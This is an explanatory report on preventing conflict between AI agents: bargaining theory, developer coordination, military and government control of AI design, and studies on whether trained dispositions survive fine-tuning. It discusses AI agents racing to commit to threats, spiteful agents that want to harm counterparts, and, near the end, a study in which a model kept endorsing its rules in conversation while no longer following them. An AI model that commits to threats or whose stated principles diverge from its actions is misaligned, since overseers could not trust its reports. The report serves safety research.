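# Military and Government Control of AI Development and the Influence of AI Developers on Conflict Between AI Systems

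## Why plans to prevent conflict between AI systems rely on developers

An AI agent is a system that acts on someone's behalf over many steps, for instance by negotiating a contract or running a company's network defenses. The companies that build these agents largely decide how the agents bargain, threaten, make commitments and refuse, so some researchers hope to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems by influencing those companies. But governments have started to gain a say in the same decisions, partly through defense contracts. If governments decide how AI agents behave, it is unclear whether influencing AI companies would still help prevent conflict between those agents.

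AI conflict reduction is work meant to stop AI systems, or people acting through them, from fighting, coercing each other or carrying out threats when a settlement would have been better for all sides. Much of the theory comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how advanced AI could cause suffering on an enormous scale. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) sets out a research agenda for the subject. It covers AI with effects on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, including narrow tools used by people, so the problem can arise even where people make the final decision. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (Torges, 2021) argues that AI developers are better placed to solve the problem than the more capable actors, human or machine, who come after them.

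### How capable and faithful agents can fail to settle

A bargaining failure is an outcome worse for every party than an agreement they could have reached. War is the usual example. Two states that fight over a province end up with some division of it, minus the dead and the ruined cities, and they could have agreed on a division beforehand. Why would rational parties ever fight, then? Clifton takes the answer from the political scientist James Fearon, who in 1995 defended three explanations:

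- The parties cannot credibly commit to the terms of a peaceful settlement.
- Each side has private information about its chances of winning, and a reason to misrepresent it.
- The stakes are indivisible, and no side payment makes up for losing them.

Clifton gives the last of these less weight because of an example from another political scientist, Robert Powell. Two countries dispute a territory worth *d* to each. The first would win a war with probability *p*, and war would cost each side *c*. Fighting is then worth *pd* − *c* to the first country and (1 − *p*)*d* − *c* to the second. But if both trust a war simulator that gives the first country the same probability *p*, they can run it once and give the whole territory to the simulated winner, and each saves *c*. Say the territory is worth 100, the first country wins 60 percent of the time and war costs each side 20. Fighting is worth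 40 to the first country and 20 to the second, while the simulated war is worth 60 and 40, and the territory doesn't have to be divided. This requires the loser to honor the result and both countries to agree on *p* beforehand. These are again the problems of commitment and private information, which Clifton considers the most plausible causes of war between rational agents.

The Center on Long-Term Risk has a longer list of causes of conflict for AI. It includes uncertainty about the other side's strength or resolve, inability to commit to a deal, incompatible commitments, and observation errors that lead one side to punish a violation that never happened. In 1983, for example, a Soviet warning system falsely reported a nuclear launch, which the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged to be a false alarm. The last cause is agents that don't want to find a deal or that want to do harm.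 Only this cause requires an agent to be at odds with its owner, since the others can produce conflict even between agents that serve their owners faithfully.

Incompatible commitments are easiest to see in the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each can swerve or drive on. With the payoffs that Clifton uses, both get 0 if both swerve, a lone swerver loses 1 while the other driver gains 1, and both lose 10 if they crash. Each driver would like to be the first to throw away the steering wheel in full view of the other, who must then swerve. If both do it at once, they crash. Drivers who cannot commit may also crash. In the game's mixed equilibrium, each driver chooses at random, with odds such that neither can do better by changing strategy. At these payoffs each drives on one time in ten, so they crash in one game in a hundred. Clifton fears a similar race between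 AI agents, or between their overseers, to commit to threats before the other side does. Making agents more transparent to each other could help or hurt, because an agent gains from committing to a threat only if the other side can see the commitment.

Torges illustrates the point about faithfulness with the Cuban Missile Crisis. In 1962 the American and Soviet governments both regarded total nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, so both were loosely "aligned" with human values. They still came to the brink of a war so bad that each would probably have preferred complete surrender. Torges thinks a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev would have had no guarantee of doing better. The two governments did settle, so the case does not show how often such bargaining fails, but it does support the narrower claim that a shared horror of the outcome is no guarantee against it.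 In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that aligning each agent with its own owner does not prevent conflict if the owners' interests diverge. The owners would endorse some of that conflict on reflection, but not all of it.

Bargaining can also fail when nobody has made a threat. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had copies of one language model represent three groups, with instructions to get the best payoff for their own group. One representative requested a plan, another chose the only offer, and all three had to approve it. In one game, the second representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60 points to the three groups. The proposer instead offered one worth 77, 33 and 71, which the second representative voted down, leaving the groups with the 41, 42 and 42 points they received without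 an agreement. Only 6 of 60 games ended in a deal that helped all three groups, although a proposer choosing at random from the four plans would have put such a deal to the vote about half the time. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups gained under each plan, the number rose to 31.

The model, Qwen3-Next-80B, is far from the strongest available, and a better one might not need the hint. But the representatives protected their groups' interests in the vote and still lost the deal, and a small change to what the software displayed fixed the problem. This is a matter of agent design, the choices in training, instructions and surrounding software that determine how an AI agent bargains, threatens, commits and refuses.

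### Incompatible rules and incompatible beliefs

Torges focuses on two obstacles that, on this argument, bargaining skill cannot remove. The first appears in the game Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people would rather attend either concert together than go alone, but disagree about which one. Going together to either concert is efficient, meaning that neither person can do better without the other doing worse, and nothing in the game determines which concert they should choose. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses an asymmetric version in which going to Bach together is worth 4 to one person and 1 to the other, going to Stravinsky together is worth 2 to each, and going separately is worth nothing. Three reasonable ideas of fairness lead to three different answers in this version.

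| Rule | Bach (4, 1) | Stravinsky (2, 2) | Fair coin (3, 1.5 on average) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | Bach |
| Best result for the worse-off side | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | Stravinsky |
| Highest product (the "Nash" rule) | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | Coin |

An agent built to maximize the total benefit and an agent built to favor the worse-off side can both be fair-minded and still choose different concerts. In Torges's grimmer version, one side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to divide a territory, and war follows if the other side refuses. An agent that accepts every offer invites bad ones, so it can benefit from a standing commitment to reject unfair offers. AI agents might acquire such commitments from competitive training, from imitating people, or from overseers who add them deliberately.

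The other obstacle is a difference in beliefs. In a threat game with Clifton's payoffs, the target loses 5 if it gives in and 10 if the threat is carried out. The threatener gains 5 if the target gives in and loses 2 if it carries out the threat. The target does not know whether the threatener is committed. If it puts the chance at *p*, it expects to lose 10*p* by refusing, so it gives in only when *p* is above one half. Suppose the target's estimate is 0.3, but the threatener thinks it is 0.7. The threatener commits because it expects the target to give in, the target refuses because it thinks the threat is probably a bluff, and the threatener carries out the threat, so both lose. If the threatener had known that the target's estimate was 0.3, it would have expected the refusal and had no reason to commit.

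A machine-learning system's starting beliefs can depend on the random values its training began with, or on which opponents it happened to meet. Evidence may not remove the resulting differences between systems, because an agent with something to hide gives others little to learn from.

Torges argues that leaving conflict prevention to later, more capable AI systems may fail because training may already have locked in their rules and beliefs by then. Picking a common rule would also favor one side over the other, which makes it another bargaining problem of the same kind. Torges calls this "incompatibility problems all the way down." The regress shows that failure is possible but is little evidence of how likely it is, since two agents facing ruin have a strong reason to accept almost any common rule. Torges allows that many advanced agents may be reasonable enough to look for principles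 both can accept, but doubts that training will reliably select for this. The Center on Long-Term Risk concedes that superintelligent agents would often find ways to cooperate, but it worries partly that systems in a fast and competitive environment may have little time to work out how to bargain.

The evidence is mixed on whether greater capability helps current models bargain. In a one-shot bargaining game in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), the larger of two OpenAI open-weight models earned clearly more for both sides than the smaller one, but giving a model more reasoning did not improve the results.

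### Does separate development make things worse?

The case for relying on developers also assumes that these failures are more likely between systems from different companies. Torges argues that training rewards an agent for reaching agreement with the counterparts it meets in training, and a rival company's agent may be nothing like them. Torges draws a parallel with bargaining between people. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Torges cites work in which Western university students offered 42 to 48 percent on average, while average offers across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 percent. Studies that pair people from different cultures mostly find less cooperation. Torges considers this weak evidence because distrust of strangers alone would produce the same result.

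Stastny and colleagues tested the premise with small learning agents that they trained separately and then paired. In games with a single obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents generally cooperated. In lopsided bargaining games, pairs that followed the same fairness rule did somewhat worse than agents trained together, and pairs that followed different rules did much worse. The researchers then built agents that could switch to another fairness rule when they noticed their opponent following it. These agents failed to coordinate only when they had no acceptable rule in common.

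However, a flexible agent that will accept either of two rules ends up with whichever one a stubborn opponent insists on. So a developer that unilaterally makes its agents accommodating gives an advantage to developers that don't. This is the main reason the proposals call for agreement among developers instead of asking each one to make its agents more accommodating.

Experiments with language models fit the premise less well. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) tested pairs of models that bought from a common pool of resources for private projects, with no reward for either if they overbought. Every model could solve the scenarios alone with full information, but pairs still missed the best joint result in many rounds. When the two sides' goals clashed most, mixed pairs did better than matched ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 mini achieved 79.8 percent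 of the possible joint reward, compared with 63.7 percent for two copies of Claude and 68.2 percent for two copies of GPT-5 mini. The mixed pair did better because it overbought less often, though it reached the exact optimum in 34.4 percent of rounds, slightly below the 38.4 percent of the GPT-5 mini pairs.

Losing a round of that game has minor consequences and the players get another try, so it is quite different from an ultimatum backed by weapons, and nobody had built the models around rival ideas of fairness. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that models with a shared origin will bargain smoothly. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) provides another, since copies of GPT-5.6 scored only 0.47 to 0.60 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public-goods game and Bach or Stravinsky, on a scale where 1.00 is the best joint outcome. However, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality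 but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports differences in cooperation between providers and between generations of models, and such differences could lead to the problem Torges describes. The premise looks sound for agents with fixed and conflicting rules, but it is unclear whether the agents that companies sell will be like that.

### Why developers might agree more easily than later actors

If the agents cannot count on settling these questions between themselves, someone could settle them beforehand. Torges thinks developers have an advantage here because, early on, they can hardly tell whether a given bargaining rule will help their own system or a rival's, but they know that a catastrophic conflict would be bad.

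Two small games, with illustrative numbers that do not come from Torges, show why that matters. Two developers can both adopt arrangement A, both adopt arrangement B, or adopt different arrangements.

| Outcome | Neither knows whom an arrangement favors | Each knows its favorite |
|---|---|---|
| Both adopt A | 3, 3 | 4, 2 |
| Both adopt B | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| They adopt different arrangements | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

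In the middle column, one arrangement will be worth 4 to a developer and the other 2, but the developer doesn't know which, so it expects 3 from either. Talking is enough to reach an agreement, because if one developer proposes A, the other has no reason to object, and neither gains by going back on it.

In the right-hand column, each side has a reason to hold out. Suppose they choose without communicating and play the mixed equilibrium. If the first developer picks A with probability *x*, the second expects 2*x* from picking A and 4(1 − *x*) from picking B. These are equal when *x* is 2/3, and by symmetry each side picks its own favorite two times in three. They fail to match 5 times in 9, either because both insist on their favorites (probability 4/9) or because both give way (1/9). Each side expects 4/3, less than the 2 it would get by conceding outright. This is a benchmark for play without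 communication, not a forecast of what developers or governments would do. Real parties talk, and this helps them coordinate. In the games that Yao and colleagues ran, communication raised joint rewards from 18.0 to 63.2 percent of the maximum where goals conflicted most.

Torges adds that human negotiators tend to fear losses more than they value gains, and care less than they might about how large the potential gains are. This inclines them to put avoiding disaster ahead of bargaining for better terms. They may also not know what the best available deals are, which gives them less reason to hold out but risks their settling for a mediocre one.

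None of this makes agreement certain. When one developer moves first and visibly, its rival's best response is to adapt. But in a close race, each may commit to its choices before seeing the other's. Over a series of releases, a developer may also accept a bad round or two in the hope that the other gives way. Torges finds agreement close to guaranteed only where one developer is clearly ahead. The argument also depends more on when the choice is made than on whether a company makes it. It assumes that whoever chooses doesn't yet know who will benefit, which holds only early on and could also hold for a defense ministry choosing then.

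### What developers could agree on

Torges sees two broad options for developers. They can keep their AI systems separate and give them compatible features, or they can build one joint system through a shared project or a merger. Torges finds a joint system more appealing because it removes bargaining between AI systems altogether and is harder to back out of. But the owners would still have to agree on what the system should do for each of them, and a joint system takes far more administration. Torges knows of no case in which actors merged or built a single system to solve a coordination problem. When Britain joined the American atomic bomb project, or European countries founded the CERN physics laboratory, they were mostly pooling money and expertise. Compatible features seem more likely, particularly between national projects, which "may be far more reluctant to join forces."

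Nobody can simply type a belief or a fairness rule into a neural network, so in practice developers would coordinate on things that shape behavior indirectly, such as rewards, training environments and limits on what an agent can learn to do. Torges gives these examples:

- a common measure of joint welfare for the systems to pursue, with policies for recognizing and punishing departures from it
- a procedure for high-stakes negotiations, including a way to combine the agents' separate pictures of the situation and a rule for choosing an outcome from the combined picture
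- common instructions for the people who approve or reject an agent's conduct while training it to bargain
- written guidelines on how an agent should behave in high-stakes bargaining, where developers steer their systems with natural language

Clifton also discusses surrogate goals, added goals that redirect threats against an agent toward something its owner does not care about.

An agreement about design can change the outcome of a game. Clifton describes a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, due to the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, that reads its opponent's code, cooperates if the code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both parties submit this program, they cooperate, and neither gains by submitting something else. Clifton also gives the example of two robots that must each press a button, where reading a robot's code is of limited use if nothing guarantees that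 the robot presses the button the code selects. Better knowledge of how to make commitments could also make threats more effective.

### Developer-centered leverage

Most of the measures Torges proposes are aimed at AI developers. They include raising awareness of the problem among leading developers, giving them forums in which to negotiate, and holding tournaments where different laboratories' systems interact before release. These measures rely on developer-centered leverage, the ability to reduce conflict by influencing the organizations that build AI agents rather than the governments that use them. This approach is attractive because the relevant developers are few and probably know one another.

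This leverage depends on three conditions. First, the developer must be the one who chooses the feature, rather than a customer or regulator. Second, the developer must be open to persuasion, which is easier to imagine for a feature with few drawbacks than for one that leaves its agents open to exploitation. Third, the feature must survive into deployment. If an army can rewrite the instructions, retrain the model or replace the software around it, the developer's promise may cover an agent that is never used. State control could undo any of these conditions, and losing one would remove the leverage. For example, a company that still writes the guidelines for its commercial models might have no say over the military version, where the most dangerous bargaining could take place.

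Researchers who accept everything up to this point can still disagree about what state control would do to the plan. Their disagreement comes down to four points:

- who decides how military models behave, the companies that train them or the governments that buy them
- how far state control of AI development will go
- whether security establishments, meaning the ministries, armed forces, intelligence agencies and political leaders who decide a state's security policy, would want agents designed to avoid conflict
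- what past efforts to persuade those establishments achieved

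## The view that state control returns the problem to persuading states

On the most pessimistic view, if states controlled AI, reducing conflict between AI systems would again depend on the old task of persuading governments that distrust each other to accept limits on their weapons. No single author makes this whole argument, so this section combines claims from several writers, some of whom would reject the conclusion.

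1. Advanced AI becomes central to military power.
2. States therefore take control of the design of the most important agents.
3. Security establishments judge a design by the advantage it gives them over rivals.
4. Outsiders have little access to the people who decide.
5. AI conflict reduction therefore inherits the difficulties of arms control, and influence over companies no longer helps.

### Who holds which part

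The claim about military power is the most widely held. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *IV. The Project*, from his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that AI much smarter than people will probably make the whole US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and that a lead of a few months could then decide a war. The Department of War (2026), as the US government now calls the Pentagon, expects AI to redefine military affairs within a decade. In the memorandum that sets out the department's AI strategy, Secretary Pete Hegseth describes the change as a race.

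Writers who expect states to take control give different reasons. Aschenbrenner thinks no startup can protect advanced AI from spies or be trusted to command it, and he predicts some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, perhaps through contracts like Boeing's. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also stresses espionage, arguing that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. The technology analyst Ben Thompson gives a harsher reason in a passage that Gruber (2026) reprinted. Thompson argues that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have had an incentive to destroy it. Wiblin sums up the resulting choice for an AI company as full subservience or destruction. But the comparison applies only if AI becomes as powerful as nuclear weapons, and Thompson accepts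 that current models are not.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues from historical precedent. Nuclear technology, the internet, space launch, telecommunications and cryptography all came under state authority by different paths, and Grogan expects the same of AI. Cryptography fits this pattern less well. By Grogan's own account, the US government treated encryption as a munition and demanded access to the keys, but the technology then spread beyond the reach of regulators. Grogan also means control over national-security applications, which is narrower than control over the technology itself.

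Some of those who expect state control don't want it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a US national project likely but very dangerous, partly because other countries would see it as a weapons program. In a scenario from RAND's *AI and Geopolitics*, nationalization in the United States leads other governments to start their own programs because they fear being left behind. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) warns that the hope of national advantage would push a national project to move quickly. These sources support the claim that states think in terms of relative advantage, and so does Hegseth's memorandum, in which he tells the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment." But that judgment is about speed, and it doesn't settle whether a general would prefer an agent that bargains well to one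 that bargains aggressively.

Grogan makes the strongest claim about access, predicting that commercial and classified AI will permanently diverge and that the public will be unable to see or measure what the classified systems can do. Security clearances go to individuals after a background investigation, and a company can't earn one by publishing a safety policy. Grogan adds that the government decides who may sell at all, so it is not an ordinary buyer that might respond to a better product or stronger safety credentials.

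### Endorsed and unendorsed conflict

How much a change of control would matter depends partly on the kind of conflict. In a series of essays on when technical work can reduce conflict between highly capable AI systems, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) call a conflict unendorsed if it results from decisions that none of the systems' human overseers would endorse after proper reflection. A conflict does not count as endorsed just because overseers approved the decisions at the time, since AI systems may already have distorted their judgment.

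Technical work mainly addresses conflict that overseers don't endorse, for example by training agents to avoid rash commitments or giving them ways to prove what they know to an opponent. If the overseers want the conflict, the task is to change their motives, which Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni do not cover in their essays.

They also explain how agents that try to serve their overseers could still start a war that nobody wanted. For this to happen, an agent must lack some skill needed for cooperation or misunderstand what its overseers want from the bargain, for example by misjudging how bad they think a war would be. Consulting the overseers must also fail to prevent the conflict, for instance because a catastrophe has left them unable to intervene.

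Suppose a company's AI agent disables a competitor's power supply to force it out of a market. Almost any company would disown this, if only because its managers could go to prison, so designing the agent better is a sensible remedy. Now suppose a defense ministry's agent disables an enemy's power grid in a war that the cabinet approved. The agent has done what the ministry wanted, so the ministry has no reason to redesign it. Governments also make threats that they intend to keep. A government that relies on nuclear deterrence may have considered for decades whether it would retaliate, and still endorse doing so.

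When states are the overseers, more of the possible conflict is endorsed, and technical work can prevent less of it. One determined aggressor is enough to make a conflict endorsed, because the definition of unendorsed conflict excludes any decision that even one side's overseers endorse. However, a state can become an overseer without owning a laboratory, by buying an agent and sending it into a dispute. State control over design also leaves no company in a position to refuse.

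State control could also increase unendorsed conflict. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni warn that selecting agents for outperforming others, rather than for performing well in absolute terms, can produce agents that want to harm their counterparts. Hegseth's strategy memorandum includes Swarm Forge, a competition to find new ways of fighting with and against AI, and Ender's Foundry, which is meant to speed up simulations. The memorandum doesn't say that either project would train models. If one did, it might create this risk, and a spiteful agent could pull its own government into an unwanted war. A ministry would have selfish reasons to fix that problem, which would take technical work.

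### A ministry in place of a company

Outsiders can promote conflict-avoiding designs through a developer only if the developer chooses the design, they can persuade it, and its choice survives into deployment. In a state-run project, one institution both builds and uses the agent, so the builder still chooses the design and no customer can remove it afterwards. A ministry that adopted a conflict-avoiding design could order every unit to keep it, though it could also drop the design overnight without anyone outside noticing. Most of the difficulty is in persuading the ministry to adopt it.

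Torges expects developers to agree fairly easily because, early on, they can't tell which arrangement will favor them. A government ministry has staff to work this out, and it knows its country's disputed borders, allies and approximate strength. It can guess that a bargaining rule that rewards military strength would suit a strong country, and that a rule that protects the worse-off side would suit a weak one. This makes states more likely to hold out for the rule that favors them. The effect may be modest, since today's borders are a poor guide to what AI agents will bargain over in ten years. Even states that know their interests can agree when none of them can settle a matter alone, as they did over the radio spectrum.

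Secrecy keeps researchers from finding out whether anyone followed their advice. It also keeps rivals from seeing the design, so any restraint in it does little to reassure them. Even the list of relevant projects is partly secret, since Hegseth's memorandum has a classified annex. A few outside researchers might obtain clearances, but they would then have much less freedom to discuss what they saw.

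Persuading a state also means persuading many officials. A company's chief executive can often decide a question of agent design alone, but in a government the armed service that uses the agent, the intelligence agencies, the lawyers, the diplomats and the political leadership might each be able to block a proposal. If, hypothetically, five offices each had an independent 80 percent chance of agreeing, the proposal would pass about one time in three.

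The Pentagon is trying to reduce the number of vetoes. Hegseth created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute, and he promised "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress," according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Fewer vetoes would help a conflict-avoiding design only if the leadership wanted it. If the design seemed to slow things down, the board could remove it as a barrier.

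Finally, companies depend on users and employees who can leave. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to a Pentagon contract hours after the government had labeled its rival Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Removals of the ChatGPT app then jumped by nearly 300 percent in a day, compared with a typical 9 percent, and nearly 900 employees of OpenAI and Google signed an open letter, according to City AM's *OpenAI rewrites Pentagon AI deal following backlash*. Nolan (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* that OpenAI's chief executive conceded within days that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy." The company reopened the deal to add a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

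A ministry has no customers to lose and no investors who can sell their shares. Its researchers may not be free to quit, either. Aschenbrenner expects a government project to involve extreme vetting, constant monitoring and "reduced freedom to leave." Legislators, courts and voters could still constrain the project, and Aschenbrenner trusts such institutions more than company boards, but secrecy limits what they can act on.

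The OpenAI episode gives only limited support for relying on companies. Outside pressure moved the company quickly on surveillance, an issue the public understands, but Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote on X that the new terms did not address autonomous weapons. Such pressure may do nothing for the obscure choices that matter most for bargaining, since hundreds of thousands of people are unlikely to delete an app over how its agents divide the gains from a deal.

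### Where the argument is weakest

Even if security establishments care about relative advantage, it matters how much they care. In the earlier example of a territory worth 100, fighting would leave the first country with 40 and the second with 20. Suppose each country subtracts from its own result a fraction *k* of whatever its rival gets. The range of divisions that both would accept instead of fighting is then 40(1 − *k*)/(1 + *k*) wide.

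| Weight on the rival's result (*k*) | First country's share in an acceptable division | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 to 80 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 53.3 to 66.7 | 13.3 |
| 1 | exactly 60 | 0 |

Rivalry makes a settlement harder to find, but it rules one out only when a country dislikes its rival's gains as much as it values its own. Such a country would be indifferent between peace and a war that hurt both sides equally. Most governments are not like this, particularly those facing nuclear weapons.

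States also want to avoid unendorsed conflict, and the two leading AI powers have taken some steps to avoid it. In September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Bessent said this had "nothing to do with competition" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

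A rule of this kind addresses one of the two causes of unendorsed conflict, agents' failure to consult their overseers. Agents could still bargain badly, and the human in charge might hear about it only once a deal was out of reach. The rule also wouldn't prevent wars that leaders want. Still, it suggests that states don't see every AI question as a contest. Siddiqui and McGurk (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, reach a similar view about research. They judged research areas by whether the work could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or create opportunities for harm, and found that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation.

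Companies also seek relative advantage. Aschenbrenner fears that competition could push all the laboratories to race and at least some to neglect safety. A company that expects to lose customers to a rival with tougher negotiating agents has much the same reason as a ministry to reject an accommodating design. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues that the founders of both companies set out to resist corporate incentives but were co-opted by them. It proposes public ownership in the service of democratic values, so a state could control AI without handing it to the security establishment. Torges asks how far antitrust law would let developers coordinate, which may be an obstacle for companies but not for governments.

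Some agreements on agent design differ from arms control. A state that secretly keeps missiles it promised to scrap gains from cheating, so such treaties need inspections. Torges points out that a party that departs from an agreement on compatible features also hurts itself, so in theory nobody has to monitor the agreement. This could hold for a common negotiating procedure, but it would not hold for a promise to make fewer threats, which a state could gain from breaking.

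Torges remarks that national projects may be reluctant to join forces to build a single system. This is much weaker evidence that governments would refuse to make separate systems compatible.

The largest gap in the argument is that a state can control how an AI system is used without controlling how it is designed. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* divides state control into custody of a system, authority over its release, control over access and the final right to decide. A government could hold the first three without changing how a company trains its models. Hegseth's memorandum orders lawful-use contract terms, which let the government use a model for any lawful purpose without further limits set by the company. These terms do not affect how the company trains its models. The memorandum also calls for the newest models within 30 days of their public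 release. That leaves little time for retraining, so military agents would probably keep many of the bargaining habits they acquired in commercial training.

Other parts of the same document do affect how AI is designed. It makes "model objectivity" a main criterion for buying AI, which gives companies a reason to train for whatever scores well on the government's tests. It calls for modular systems whose parts other suppliers can replace without the main contractor's help. It also starts a project, Agent Network, to develop agents for work ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. This would put much of the instructions and surrounding software under the Pentagon's control. These layers can strongly affect bargaining. In Ali's three-group game, changing what the software displayed turned many failed negotiations into deals. If a government also holds a model's weights, the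 learned numbers that determine its behavior, it can retrain the model. Grogan expects governments to prefer openly available models because no vendor can take them away.

### Worthless, or one route among several

The stronger of the argument's two possible conclusions is that influence over developers becomes worthless. That would require states to control every layer of design in every agent that could start a serious conflict, and to replace whatever bargaining behavior the models had learned from companies. Techniques that researchers work out with companies would also have to be useless to a ministry, which seems unlikely. For example, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni propose a manual on how overseers can train their AI systems to avoid failures of cooperation, and a defense ministry could follow it as well as a company could.

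The weaker conclusion is that developers become one route among several. It requires only that governments decide some important features of some important agents, which the Pentagon already plans to do. Researchers would then need to persuade officials and the contractors who write the surrounding software, as well as the laboratories, and persuading any one of these groups would affect only part of an agent. The evidence fits this conclusion much better than the strong one, which comes closest to the truth for wars that governments endorse. Agent design can do little to prevent such wars, no matter who controls it, and the main thing a company can do is refuse to take part for as long as the government allows.

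## The views that influence over AI design would survive or grow under state control

A government that takes charge of AI may still depend on companies to build it, so one hopeful view holds that developers would keep much of their influence over how military agents bargain, threaten and refuse. Another view welcomes state control because a government can sign treaties, guard a model against foreign spies and close down rival projects, and so might prevent conflict between AI systems more easily than companies could. People who hold the first view would keep working with companies and try to get good designs adopted early, while those who hold the second would put more effort into how a government project is set up.

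### What companies would still decide

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield argues that the US government would want AI companies as willing partners because they have most of the expertise. The government would probably rely on the Defense Production Act, which mainly makes companies fill government orders first and gives officials much less control over how engineers do their work.

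Even proposals for government-led projects would have companies build the AI. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes that several governments pay one or more companies to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people.

Under a contract like this, company staff would still write training examples, choose rewards and decide what counts as a good answer in a negotiation exercise. Few officials would want to settle such details. A ministry that orders an agent for planning supply routes will probably say a lot about fuel and trucks, and nothing about how the agent should respond to an ultimatum. The agent's response would then depend on its earlier training.

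### Do trained dispositions survive later training?

This view depends on the effects of earlier training lasting through later stages. A language model first learns from a large body of text (pretraining). Developers then use examples and rewards to turn it into an assistant (post-training). A military customer may train it further on the customer's own material (fine-tuning). No published experiment seems to have followed a bargaining disposition through all of these stages, so the evidence comes from other kinds of behavior.

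In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. About 1 percent of one model's training text was invented documents in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions and behave well. After the same post-training, all the models answered thousands of questions on subjects such as deception and seeking power, each offering one good and one bad action. With a standard prompt asking for good behavior, the model trained on these documents chose the bad action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for a model trained without them. But the post-training didn't train against this tendency toward good behavior, and it left out several methods that leading developers now use.

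The evidence is less clear on how early in training a disposition has to be introduced. In the same study, adding the documents only in the last 1 percent of training worked almost as well as adding them throughout, with bad choice rates of 15.2 and 13.2 percent respectively. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found a larger advantage for starting early. They added short first-person reflections on values to about a tenth of the pretraining documents, and compared this with adding the same reflections only near the end. On moral dilemmas that the training had not covered, the early start did better by about 4 percentage points in a small model and 19 points in a larger one trained on five times as much text. If this trend continued, a customer who received a finished model would find it hard to reproduce or replace the values instilled in pretraining.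 However, even the larger model had only 3 billion parameters, and the benefit shrank when the post-training did not match the values from pretraining.

Ordinary fine-tuning seems to leave a model's dispositions mostly unchanged. In *Objective Matters* (2026), training a model on school mathematics problems changed its measured personality traits only modestly, and most of the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. The only direct military evidence fits this pattern. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues report that a military version of an open model refused 96.7 percent of a set of sensitive military questions, compared with 97.0 percent for the original. Its refusals fell to 29.0 percent only after the researchers deliberately reduced them.

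Values instilled by earlier training are much less likely to survive later training that deliberately opposes them. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment set in a fictional shipping business, where a model picks one of five ships for a trade route. The researchers first trained the model on 190 million tokens (word fragments) of documents describing a charter of rules for choosing ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 example decisions in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, changed to favor profit over the charter. After that, the model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time.

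After this reversal, the model still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. So an outside researcher who interviewed a military agent about its principles might get reassuring answers but learn little about how it would act. A tester would have to put the agent into realistic negotiations, which a classified program might not allow.

The study's second warning is about rules that the later training never demonstrates. In one experiment, the fine-tuning examples all followed the charter but illustrated only five of its seven clauses. The earlier documents included examples of models following the other two clauses, and they raised the largest model's compliance with those two from 19 to 53 percent. When the researchers replaced these examples with descriptions, the gain shrank. Instructions for a nuclear crisis might have the same problem, since developers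 can describe such a crisis but have few real examples to show.

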